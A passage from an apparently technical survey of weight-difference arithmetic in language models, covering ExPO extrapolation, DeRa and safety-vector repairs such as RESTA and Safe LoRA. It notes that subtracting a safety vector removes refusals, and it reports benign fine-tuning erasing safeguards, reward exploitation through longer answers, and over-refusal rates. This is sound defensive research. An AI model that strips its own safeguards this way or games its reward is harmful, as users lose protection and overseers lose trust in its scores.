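To check whether the pattern was specific to math, they repeated some comparisons with source models trained on code. Two differences from code training on Qwen3 raised the coding average of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 2.3 and 1.9 points. One of them lowered Qwen2.5's coding average by 6.4 points, and two differences based on size lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 2.6 and 6.0. The signs mostly agree with the math results, but the gains from Qwen3 sources are small. These tests also don't show that a difference learned from math improves coding.

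### Whether transfer can beat direct training

Some recipients scored higher than the same model trained directly, but only when the direct run was of limited length. Fu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with 400 steps of reinforcement learning, and it averaged 44.5 on four math competitions. Transfer from the 4-billion-parameter model after 500 steps gave 47.5. Transfer from Skywork-7B gave 52.5, but that model's difference included the effects of several kinds of post-training rather than a single run of reinforcement learning.

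The paper's own analysis of the training runs is less favorable to transfer. Training the larger model directly worked better than transferring from a source trained for a similar number of steps. Transfer from the 4-billion-parameter source ended slightly ahead, but only with 1,200 steps of source training and far more total compute.

In the October study, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 44.71 after 500 steps of direct training and 45.96 with the best transferred difference. But 1,200 steps of direct training raised its score to 50.10. A lead of a point or two over a short training run is therefore weak evidence that transfer can outperform longer direct training.

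Fu and colleagues also compared the policy shift from training the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the shift from training the 8-billion-parameter model directly, token by token, on 2,048 of the larger model's answers. The median correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the signal used in ordinary distillation. The median rank correlation was 0.32, which suggests that the two shifts are similar mainly on the tokens that training changed most.

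## Scaling the weight difference: interpolation and extrapolation

Researchers can also scale a weight difference and add it back to the starting model. Adding half of the difference (interpolation) gives a partly post-trained model without any further training. Adding one and a half times the difference (extrapolation) goes past the post-trained model, and in several experiments this improved the model's answers. Part of the improvement is only apparent, though, because extrapolation also amplifies the side effects of post-training, including a tendency to write longer answers.

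### The line through two checkpoints

For a starting checkpoint θ⁻ and a post-trained checkpoint θ⁺, every multiplier λ gives a model on the straight line through both:

θ(λ) = θ⁻ + λ(θ⁺ − θ⁻) = (1 − λ)θ⁻ + λθ⁺

Scaling factors between 0 (the starting model) and 1 (the post-trained model) give interpolations, or weighted averages of the two models. Factors above 1 give extrapolations, in which the starting model has a negative weight. Factors below 0 move the starting model in the opposite direction from post-training, as in the experiment that subtracted toxic fine-tuning from GPT-2.

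Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced extrapolation as a way to reduce the amount of preference training needed. Their method, ExPO, takes a model after supervised fine-tuning as θ⁻ and the same model after DPO or RLHF as θ⁺, then sets λ above 1. They first tested interpolation between θ⁻ and θ⁺ for several open models. The text stayed fluent, and scores from two reward models rose as λ went from 0 to 1, roughly as linear mode connectivity would suggest.

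### The argument for extrapolation

Let S(θ) measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, and let Δθ = θ⁺ − θ⁻. For a small enough change in the weights, S is approximately a straight line:

S(θ⁻ + λΔθ) ≈ S(θ⁻) + λ ∇S(θ⁻) · Δθ

Setting λ = 1 in the first-order approximation gives a slope, ∇S(θ⁻) · Δθ, of about S(θ⁺) − S(θ⁻). If post-training raised the score S, the slope is positive, so a λ above 1 should raise it further.

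The approximation predicts unlimited improvement as λ grows, so it can't hold for every λ. It holds only when the change in weights is small. In one version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model built on Mistral, DPO moved the weights only 1/28 as far as supervised fine-tuning had. But distance only indirectly indicates whether S follows a straight line.

For extrapolation to help, the score also has to be rising at θ⁺, but the approximation uses the slope at θ⁻. Suppose the true score along the line is 6λ − 3λ². It rises from 0 at the starting checkpoint (λ = 0) to 3 at the post-trained one (λ = 1), so every interpolation behaves as expected. But the score peaks at λ = 1, then falls to 2.25 at λ = 1.5 and to 0 at λ = 2. Successful interpolation therefore doesn't show that extrapolation will work.

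If the score is still rising at θ⁺, training may have stopped too early. Zheng and colleagues favor this explanation and suggest that many released models are not fully optimized. The KL penalty could also explain the rise. Fully converged training stops where a small further gain in reward would be offset by an equal increase in the penalty, so the reward is still rising there. Extrapolating from that point is like weakening the penalty, which developers include partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

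### Extrapolating from a short training run

The strongest evidence that extrapolation can replace some training comes from shortening Zephyr's DPO training. The full run takes 478 steps, one pass through about 61,000 preference pairs. Zheng and colleagues trained versions on 10%, 20% and 40% of the steps and data, then extrapolated each. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4's. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

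| Share of training | Best λ | Length-controlled: before | Length-controlled: after | Raw: before | Raw: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

With 20% of the preferences, the extrapolated model reached a length-controlled rate of 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for full training without extrapolation. Training it and searching for λ took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for full training. When both models are extrapolated, the lead shrinks to 1.1 points, so the result is better evidence of a saving in compute than of a better final model.

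The search for λ used another 1,000 instructions, which might have given extrapolation an unfair advantage. To check this, the researchers also trained the 20% model on those instructions and their preference labels in an earlier version of the experiment. This extra training raised its reward-model score only from 4.37 to 4.46, while extrapolation raised it to 6.08.

Training longer on the same data was no substitute either. A second pass over the 20% sample raised the reward to 4.93, and extrapolation then added only 0.13. After a third pass, extrapolation didn't help. AdaGrad, an optimizer that made very slow progress here, produced a model with a reward of 3.42, but extrapolating that model with λ = 16 raised the reward to 6.25. A small early change can evidently point in a more useful direction than a larger one. This has a limit, since a model trained on only 5% of the data reached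 just 4.79, even at its best λ of 26.

### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues suspect that longer training makes the direction worse because the model learns accidental patterns in the data. One such pattern is length, as the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. To test this, they sorted the pairs so that training began with those in which the preferred answer was longer by the widest margin:

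| Training data | Reward: before | Reward: after | Tokens per answer: before | Tokens per answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 3.59 | 5.82 | 262 | 541 |
| 10%, length-biased | 4.62 | 4.69 | 770 | 810 |
| 20%, random | 4.37 | 6.08 | 294 | 567 |
| 20%, length-biased | 5.05 | 5.11 | 748 | 875 |
| 40%, random | 5.30 | 5.80 | 407 | 594 |
| 40%, length-biased | 4.90 | no gain | 671 | – |

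The models trained on length-biased data gained almost nothing from extrapolation. The researchers conclude that the bias had spoiled the direction of the weight change. However, extrapolation also roughly doubled the answer length of the models trained on random 10% and 20% samples. The length-biased models already wrote long answers, so they may have had less reward to gain from length. The rise in the length-controlled win rate shows that extrapolation did more than make answers longer, but the two effects can't be separated using the reward scores alone.

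Length also matters for interpreting the broadest test of ExPO, on twelve finished models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. Every model improved on both versions of the win rate. Six of them are shown here:

| Model | Raw: before | Raw: after | Length-controlled: before | Length-controlled: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 36.1% | 46.2% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 20.5% | 28.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
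| Tulu 2 70B | 15.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, repeated DPO | 29.2% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Starling 7B beta | 26.6% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 10.2% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 14.0% |

InternLM2 20B gained 10.1 points on the raw win rate but only about 2.4 on the length-controlled one, which suggests that most of its apparent improvement came from longer answers, which the judge favors. Across all twelve models, the average gain was 4.4 points before controlling for length and 2.1 after. The models also gained 0.02 to 0.37 points on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. Extrapolation therefore seems to improve finished models, but by about half as much as the raw win rates suggest.

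Extrapolation also tends to magnify whatever else preference training changed. The Llama 3 model's score rose from 62.2 to 64.0 on TruthfulQA but fell from 67.3 to 59.6 on GSM8K. Tulu 2 70B gained 4.2 points on TruthfulQA and lost 3.2 on GSM8K. General knowledge scores barely changed. Two Zephyr models instead gained 14 to 16 points on math, though Zheng and colleagues warn that these tests didn't use the models' usual chat format.

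### Choosing the multiplier

To choose λ, the researchers had each candidate model answer the 1,000 extra instructions, scored the answers with a reward model, and kept the λ with the highest average score. For the twelve finished models they tried values from 1.1 to 1.5, and seven models did best at 1.5, the top of the range. When λ was too large, models wrote gibberish or failed to stop, and the reward dropped sharply.

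A reward model detects a sharp drop in quality more reliably than a gradual one, because it measures what people want imperfectly. Choosing the settings with the highest score also favors those that exploit its errors. The reward model here may have favored longer responses, since the 10% model trained on length-biased data scored higher than the one trained on a random sample. If the final judge also favors longer responses, its scores won't reveal the mistake.

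*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* demonstrates this with a deliberately simple experiment. The researchers trained a small T5 model to summarize news, then trained it further with a reward that depended only on whether the summary was 40 to 50 tokens long. Strengthening the effect of this further training raised the reward, but another language model judged the summaries worse. A model can get full reward by copying the article and stopping at the right length, so using that reward to choose the multiplier would select one of the worst summarizers.

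A safer choice would need a check that doesn't share the reward's biases, such as human ratings or tests of skills that preference training is known to harm.

### When weight extrapolation fails

ExPO usually failed when Zheng and colleagues used a pretrained base model as θ⁻ and a supervised fine-tuned one as θ⁺. Some extrapolated models couldn't end their answers, or inserted formatting markers in the wrong places. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses more steps and larger updates than preference training, and it has to teach the chat format. The researchers suggest it therefore adds new knowledge, so the change is too large for the straight-line approximation.

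Extrapolation can fail if a model has already had too much preference training. Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of DPO, collapsed even at λ = 1.1, probably because it had already overfitted its reward model. In a separate test of seven other preference-training methods on two starting models, extrapolation raised the reward in 13 of 14 cases, but sometimes by as little as 0.02.

Extrapolation also depends on how the two checkpoints are related. If two assistants were trained separately from the same base, with weight changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, their difference is Δ₂ − Δ₁. Extrapolating from the first through the second adds more of Δ₂ but also removes some of Δ₁, including anything useful the first assistant learned. There is no reason to expect this to improve the second assistant, even if it is the better of the two. If the assistants have different bases, their difference also includes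 the difference between the bases, and amplifying that can make the model collapse.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, had more success with supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four base models on about 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4, took the two best checkpoints from each run, and extrapolated both from the base with λ between 1.1 and 1.5. They then averaged the two results:

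θ = θ_base + wλ₁Δ₁ + (1 − w)λ₂Δ₂

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes at the two checkpoints, and w is the weight given to the first. The idea is that two checkpoints have slightly different strengths, so averaging may offset errors that extrapolation amplified in one of them. The scores are averages over five tests of knowledge, math and code:

| Base model | Best fine-tuned checkpoint | Best extrapolated | Extrapolated and averaged |
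|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 69.6 | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.1 |

The two smaller gains are weak evidence because the researchers picked the checkpoints, multipliers and averaging weights by their scores on the same tests used to measure the gains. For Mistral Nemo, only two of the nine averages they tried scored higher than the fine-tuned checkpoints.

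The gain for Qwen2 came entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 42.8 to 60.8. Its base model scored 22.3, although other researchers got that base model to 81.0 with a math adapter. Extrapolation may therefore have helped the model present answers in the expected form more than it improved its math.

Scores generally rose and then fell as λ increased, as they did with ExPO. Where fine-tuning had lowered a model's score on a task, extrapolation lowered it further. Gemma 2 2B's scores on GSM8K and a coding test fell during fine-tuning and kept falling as λ increased. Qwen2's score on a Chinese knowledge test fell from 83.1 to 80.8 with fine-tuning and to 79.9 after extrapolation and averaging.

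These results show that extrapolating from a base model is not always harmful, but they don't necessarily contradict the failures with ExPO. Lin, Xu and colleagues used a small fine-tuning set and mostly tested short factual answers, code and math, whereas ExPO's tests relied on open-ended conversation, where trouble ending an answer would matter more.

### Scaling the difference in logits

The same line exists for logits. With strength α, the combined scores are

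z(α) = z⁻ + α(z⁺ − z⁻) = (1 − α)z⁻ + αz⁺

This is the formula for decoding-time realignment (DeRa), from *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. If the logits change linearly as the weights move from θ⁻ to θ⁺ and beyond, scaling the logit difference gives the same model as scaling the weight difference. In a real network, the two models diverge as the weight change gets larger.

The logit version has a clearer justification, because the link between α and the strength of the KL penalty doesn't depend on the weight change being small. But it takes about twice the compute and memory of a single model. Combining Zephyr's weights instead avoided the extra compute and memory but gave lower scores on MT-Bench.

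To check the theory, the researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts with several penalties and compared them with DeRa at the matching α. The win rates, as judged by a language model, agreed well even at α up to 10, and both methods showed that the original penalty had been too strong. But as α increased, DeRa and the retrained models differed more in how often they gave a higher probability to the summary people preferred. DeRa therefore seems reliable enough to narrow down which penalties are worth training with, but less reliable as an exact substitute for retraining at high α.

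Asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at α = 0. At α = 1/6, its answer expressed disapproval but still included an overview, and at α = 1 it advised against the idea. At α = 10, the answer still contained a warning, but words ran together and the text was incoherent. In another test, Google's PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy without adding anything. Its output included invented points at very low α, was good at α = 2, and at α = 5 copied the arguments word for word with stray characters between them.

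Interpolation can be just as useful as extrapolation. Zephyr's MT-Bench score was still close to its peak at α = 0.5, so the researchers retrained it with twice the penalty. The new model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its math ability. About half of the original preference training was enough to provide most of its benefit in conversation.

### Realignment in a single model

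Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, developed two ways to avoid running two full models. One trains the starting model to match the probabilities that DeRa would produce at a chosen α. They applied it to R1-Distill-1.5B, the small reasoning model, using DeepScaleR, a version with further reinforcement learning, as the post-trained model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
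|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Trained with α = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34% |
| Trained with α = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37% |
| Trained with α = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42% |
| Trained with α = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 48% |
| Trained with α = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51% |

Mild extrapolation matched or slightly beat DeepScaleR's accuracy with somewhat shorter answers. At higher α, answers kept getting shorter but accuracy fell back toward the starting model's, whereas during DeepScaleR's training answers had become both shorter and more accurate. The new training took only 200 steps, but it depended on DeepScaleR, which had taken 3,800 GPU-hours to train.

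The other method makes the strength adjustable after training. It adds a copy of the model's bottom layer, initialized to pass its input through unchanged, and trains only that copy. It then runs each input with and without the extra layer and combines the two sets of logits. This adds few parameters, but each token takes roughly two passes through the model.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with preference training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In their main experiment, the model's score on the second turn of MT-Bench conversations fell steeply as α increased. They suspected that the preference data was responsible, because it contained only single-turn exchanges, so they repeated the test after a second round of supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations:

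| α | First turn, main test | Second turn, main test | First turn, more fine-tuning | Second turn, more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.60 | 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 8.14 | 7.48 |
| 1.0 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 8.56 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 8.48 | 7.21 |
| 2.0 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 8.51 | 7.06 |

The extra fine-tuning made the decline much smaller, but the second-turn score still fell from 7.48 to 7.06 as α rose from 0.5 to 2. A single-question test would not have shown this decline. In one conversation, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when the user then asked it to list the car colors from last to first, it listed popular car colors instead of the ones in the puzzle.

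Extrapolation does not always cause this decline. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored about the same on the second turn at α = 2 as at 0.5. When DeRa was applied to the Qwen model after ordinary DPO, the second-turn score rose from 7.80 at α = 1 to 8.28 at α = 2. The extra layer was already worse than ordinary DPO on second turns at α = 1, so extrapolation probably magnified a weakness of that training. The Qwen model's math score on GSM8K also fell, from 82.2 without the preference training to 72.7 at α = 1 and 65.5 at α = 2.

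A developer can change α at any point, using a high value for the first answer and a lower one afterwards. With α = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second, the second-turn score was 7.71, compared with 7.06 when α was 2 throughout.

Negative values of α can be useful too. The researchers trained an extra layer to make a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer with short solutions, which sharply reduced its accuracy. Setting α to −0.25 pushed the model away from short solutions and raised its average accuracy on three math tests to about 4 points above the original model's.

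## Restoring safety after fine-tuning by adding a safety vector

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat on Alpaca, about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of its replies to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87%. GPT-4's average harmfulness rating rose only from 1.06 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, so many of these replies were not very harmful. With Llama 3 and a suitable learning rate, the share without a refusal phrase rose by only about 3 points, so the damage depends a good deal on the model.

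Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model may not have the data and compute to repeat the safety training. Several groups have therefore tried to restore safety by editing the weights directly, usually by adding a safety vector, a weight difference meant to capture only the effect of safety training.

### RESTA

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. They assume that fine-tuning makes the change the task needs and also removes some amount λ of the safety change:

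θ_tuned = θ_chat + δ_task − λδ_safe

Adding the safety vector with strength γ then gives

θ_tuned + γδ_safe = θ_chat + δ_task − (λ − γ)δ_safe

If γ equals λ, the result has the new skill and the original model's safety. But nobody knows λ, and it presumably differs between fine-tuned models. A γ below λ leaves some of the damage, and one above λ could make the model refuse more than the original did. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

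The difference between a chat model and its base would be a poor safety vector because it also contains everything else the model learned in post-training. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unsafe copy of Llama 2-chat by training it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. This training should leave the model's helpfulness mostly intact, so the difference should consist mainly of safety. (Subtracting the vector instead of adding it would remove safety.)

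They also tried applying DARE ("drop and rescale") to the fine-tuning update before adding the safety vector. DARE sets each entry of the update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.3, an entry d becomes d/0.7 with probability 0.7 and zero otherwise, so its expected value is still d. They hoped the safety vector would have more effect with fewer entries working against safety.

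The tests used versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and math. Each had one version trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. The table shows the average percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe:

| Test | Original | LoRA | LoRA + vector | LoRA + vector and DARE | Full | Full + vector | Full + vector and DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
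| CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The vector removed most of the damage, especially after full fine-tuning, while DARE made little difference. CatQA gives the method an advantage because the 100 questions used to build the vector came from that test. HarmfulQA covers different topics, so its results are more convincing. The vector worked less well in other languages. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, it cut the unsafe rate of the LoRA models from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

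Adding the safety vector lowered average task scores by only 0.8 points for the LoRA models and 0.1 for the fully fine-tuned ones. Later tests were less favorable. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applied RESTA to eight public fine-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and their average safety score rose only from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100.

A fixed strength is a particular problem when the amount of damage varies. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on three purely harmful datasets. After training on 100 examples from one dataset, RESTA raised the share of safe replies from 18% to 99%. After training on 500 examples from another, it raised the share only from 10% to 15%. It didn't help after training on 1,000 examples from the third. Increasing the strength raised the safety of the model trained on 500 examples to 74.4%, but the same strength cut the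 score of a model trained on harmless dialogue summaries from 50.4 to 6.3.

Li and colleagues got much better results by training the vector to restore safety. They trained a model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, and after each step they trained a small adapter to restore refusals without hurting ordinary tasks. Adding the finished adapter at a fixed strength gave 99.7% safe replies for the harmful model and a score of 50.4 for the summarizer. Simply adding a vector can therefore restore safety, but the difference between a safe model and one unsafe copy may not be the best vector to add.

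### Projecting the update with Safe LoRA

The method from Hsu and colleagues changes the fine-tuning update itself. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to get a matrix V, then computes

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying the layer's update ΔW by C keeps mainly the directions in which post-training changed the model most. Safe LoRA makes this replacement only in layers where ΔW and CΔW point in sufficiently different directions.

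The method needs no harmful data or extra training, only the base and chat weights that many developers release. V isn't specific to safety, which is why RESTA uses an unsafe copy. However, Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the base with a deliberately unsafe model.

C can also shrink the whole update, so Safe LoRA may restore safety partly by undoing the fine-tuning. In one test, training Llama 2-chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rating from 1.06 to 4.66. Applying C to every layer brought the rating back to 1.06 and gave a conversation score of 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original model. The fine-tuning had taught the model nothing useful, so restoring the original weights would have worked equally well.

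A harder test combined 1,000 dialogue summaries with the 100 harmful examples:

| Model | Llama 2: summaries | Llama 2: harmfulness | Llama 3: summaries | Llama 3: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.0 | 1.06 | 28.7 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 2.63 | 49.4 | 1.65 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 50.2 | 1.32 | 48.9 | 1.24 |
| Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 1.30 | 49.0 | 1.27 |

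Safe LoRA removed most of the harmfulness that fine-tuning had added and lowered the task score by less than a point. It changed about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and 35% in Llama 3. Mixing just 10 safety examples into the training data worked about as well. On Alpaca, Safe LoRA cut harmfulness from 2.25 to 1.09, while mixing in safety examples cut it only to 2.04. But the mix again included only 10 safety examples, this time among 50,000 others.

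Safe LoRA seems to work less well on some newer models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that with Safe LoRA, none of Llama 2's responses were harmful, but 11.0% of Llama 3.1's were. *SaLoRA* (2025) concluded that repairs made after fine-tuning, including Safe LoRA, don't fully restore safety.

### Replacing selected weights with NLSR

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, repaired smaller parts of the model. They first trained a safety adapter on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, using supervised examples and then preference training. Their method has three steps:

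1. Extrapolate from the supervised adapter W₀ through the preference-trained adapter W_a to get a safer reference, W_a + 0.9(W_a − W₀).
2. Find the 20% of entries in each layer that matter most for its output on safety examples. The paper calls these "safety-critical neurons".
3. Compare these entries in the fine-tuned model and the reference, and copy the reference's values mainly into the layers where they differ most.

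The fine-tuning sets had 1,000 examples, of which 5% were harmful. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful replies, followed by task accuracy:

| Task | No repair | Safety data mixed in | Safe LoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56.6 / 94.8 | 53.2 / 95.1 | 52.1 / 94.0 | 20.4 / 95.2 |
| News topics | 55.7 / 88.8 | 50.7 / 88.4 | 48.5 / 75.7 | 19.7 / 87.8 |
| Grade-school math | 53.2 / 51.0 | 51.0 / 48.6 | 45.0 / 27.2 | 15.4 / 55.6 |

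NLSR produced much safer models than the alternatives did and cost at most a point of accuracy, though its models still gave harmful replies to 15% to 20% of the prompts. Choosing the right entries to replace helped, since replacing random ones in the sentiment model cut harmful replies only to 46.1%.

Copying from the extrapolated reference instead of the ordinary aligned model also reduced the share of harmful replies, from 44.4% to 29.9% in a separate test on news topics. The results depended on the original safety training too. When the adapter had received only supervised training, 46.6% of replies on the sentiment task were still harmful after NLSR.

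### Changing weights and activations with Safety Arithmetic

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) combined weight arithmetic with a change to the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. They trained an unsafe copy of the chat model, subtracted the original's weights from the copy's to get a harm vector, and kept only the 10% of entries with the largest values. They then subtracted this trimmed vector from the fine-tuned model's weights before changing its activations.

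For the second step, they paired each of about 30 harmful questions with a safe answer and a harmful one. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each answer and found the main direction in which the two sets differed. The finished system adds this direction to the activations at every layer and token, then rescales them to their original size.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for two math models and a coding model:

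| Model | Before | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 79.6 | 51.4 | 79.6 | 37.7 |
| LlamaMath | 56.7 | 20.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2 | 62.1 | 88.1 | 51.5 |

The weight change produced most of the safety improvement, but in each case the two steps together worked better than either alone. The two math models lost about one point on grade-school math. The coding model still gave unsafe replies to half the requests.

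### Filtering the safety vector with LSSF

Low-rank safety subspace fusion (LSSF) starts with the same kind of vector as RESTA. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an unsafe copy of the chat model on 500 harmful examples and subtracted its weights from the original's. They argue that, besides safety, this vector contains unwanted changes to general ability, which they try to filter out before adding the vector to the fine-tuned model.

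To find the part related to safety, they gave the original chat model 128 harmful questions with safe refusals and recorded each layer's outputs. The singular value decomposition of these outputs gives a list of directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. If U contains the first r directions, the filtered repair is

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + αUUᵀδ_safe

The method can also give extra weight to the first r directions, choosing r separately for each weight matrix. If pᵢ is the share of the variation that direction i explains, r is the smallest number for which −Σpᵢ log pᵢ over the first r directions passes a set fraction of its total over all directions.

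Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models to classify questions by topic, with harmful examples mixed into the data. The table shows task accuracy and the share of harmful requests refused:

| Method | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: AdvBench | Llama 3.1: CatQA | Qwen2.5: accuracy | Qwen2.5: AdvBench | Qwen2.5: CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 63% | 4% | 12% | 68% | 20% | 12% |
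| Safety data mixed in | 64% | 87% | 15% | 68% | 96% | 21% |
| RESTA | 25% | 33% | 62% | 63% | 94% | 81% |
| LSSF | 64% | 100% | 99% | 68% | 100% | 99% |

LSSF restored nearly all refusals without reducing accuracy. RESTA did badly on Llama 3.1, perhaps partly because this test added its vector at twice the strength Bhardwaj and colleagues used. On a medical question-answering task with full fine-tuning, LSSF lowered Llama 3.1's overlap with the reference answers by only 2 points (from 44 to 42), while RESTA lowered it by 26.

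Another experiment tested the filtering more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. This raised its AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98%, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the filtered part of the same weight change gave the same refusal rate and an instruction-following score of 81.9. (Whether this makes safety a distinct part of the model is a separate question.)

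The methods differ in what they need before anyone can use them:

| Method | Where the safety information comes from | Needs the original base model? |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Chat model minus a deliberately unsafe copy | No |
| Safe LoRA | Chat model minus base model | Yes, or an unsafe copy |
| NLSR | Supervised and preference-trained safety adapters | Yes, to train the adapters |
| Safety Arithmetic | Unsafe copy, plus safe and harmful answers | No |
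| LSSF | Chat model minus a deliberately unsafe copy, plus refusals | No |

### Comparison with training on safety data

The simplest alternative is to mix examples of safe refusals into the fine-tuning data. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, compared this with several repairs after training four Llama and Qwen chat models on harmless math or medical data. These are averages over the eight combinations of model and task:

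| Method | Task score | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 60.7 | 12.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3 | 23.2% |
| Safety data mixed in | 70.3 | 12.0% |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 13.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 71.0 | 16.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9% |

Mixing in safety data returned harmful replies to their original level without lowering the task score. RESTA was nearly as safe but lost more than four fifths of the gains from fine-tuning. Safe LoRA kept the task skill but restored less safety. The best method, SafeMERGE, trains a separate adapter on safety data and blends it only into layers whose updates fail a test like Safe LoRA's. It needs safety training too, but the same adapter can repair models fine-tuned for different tasks.

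Mixing worked much less well in the experiments by Yi and Zhou and their colleagues, where the training data also contained harmful examples. It also requires control over the fine-tuning, so it can't repair a model that someone else has already trained. Another option is to train a small adapter on refusals alone. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that this cut the success rate of unseen jailbreaks to nearly zero with little effect on general performance. Safety vectors therefore seem most useful when repeating even this much training is impractical.

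### Needless refusals

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on most of these safety tests. Task scores reveal some excessive refusal, since a model that refuses math problems will fail them, but they don't measure how a model handles harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), supervised safety training cut the success of harmful requests against the Llama 3.1 base model from 65.5% to 34.3%, but raised its refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 6.0% to 59.6%. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since a version of Gemma 2 that also learned to reason about safety allowed 7.9% of the harmful requests and refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions.

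Of the five repair methods, only Safety Arithmetic measured needless refusals in its main experiments:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| WizardMath | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| LlamaMath | 10.4% | 7.4% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 7.4% | 5.7% |

Needless refusals fell for four of the five models, even as the models became safer. But the counts are small. If the percentages are out of 230 questions, as they appear to be, WizardMath went from 14 refusals to 6.

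These results can't be assumed to hold for the other methods, which change the weights differently. The check matters most for LSSF, which refused almost every harmful request, and for NLSR, which copies weights from a reference model that Yi and colleagues deliberately made safer than the original. Li and colleagues also left the finer boundary between safe and unsafe requests to future work.

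## What reversible differences mean for the security of released models

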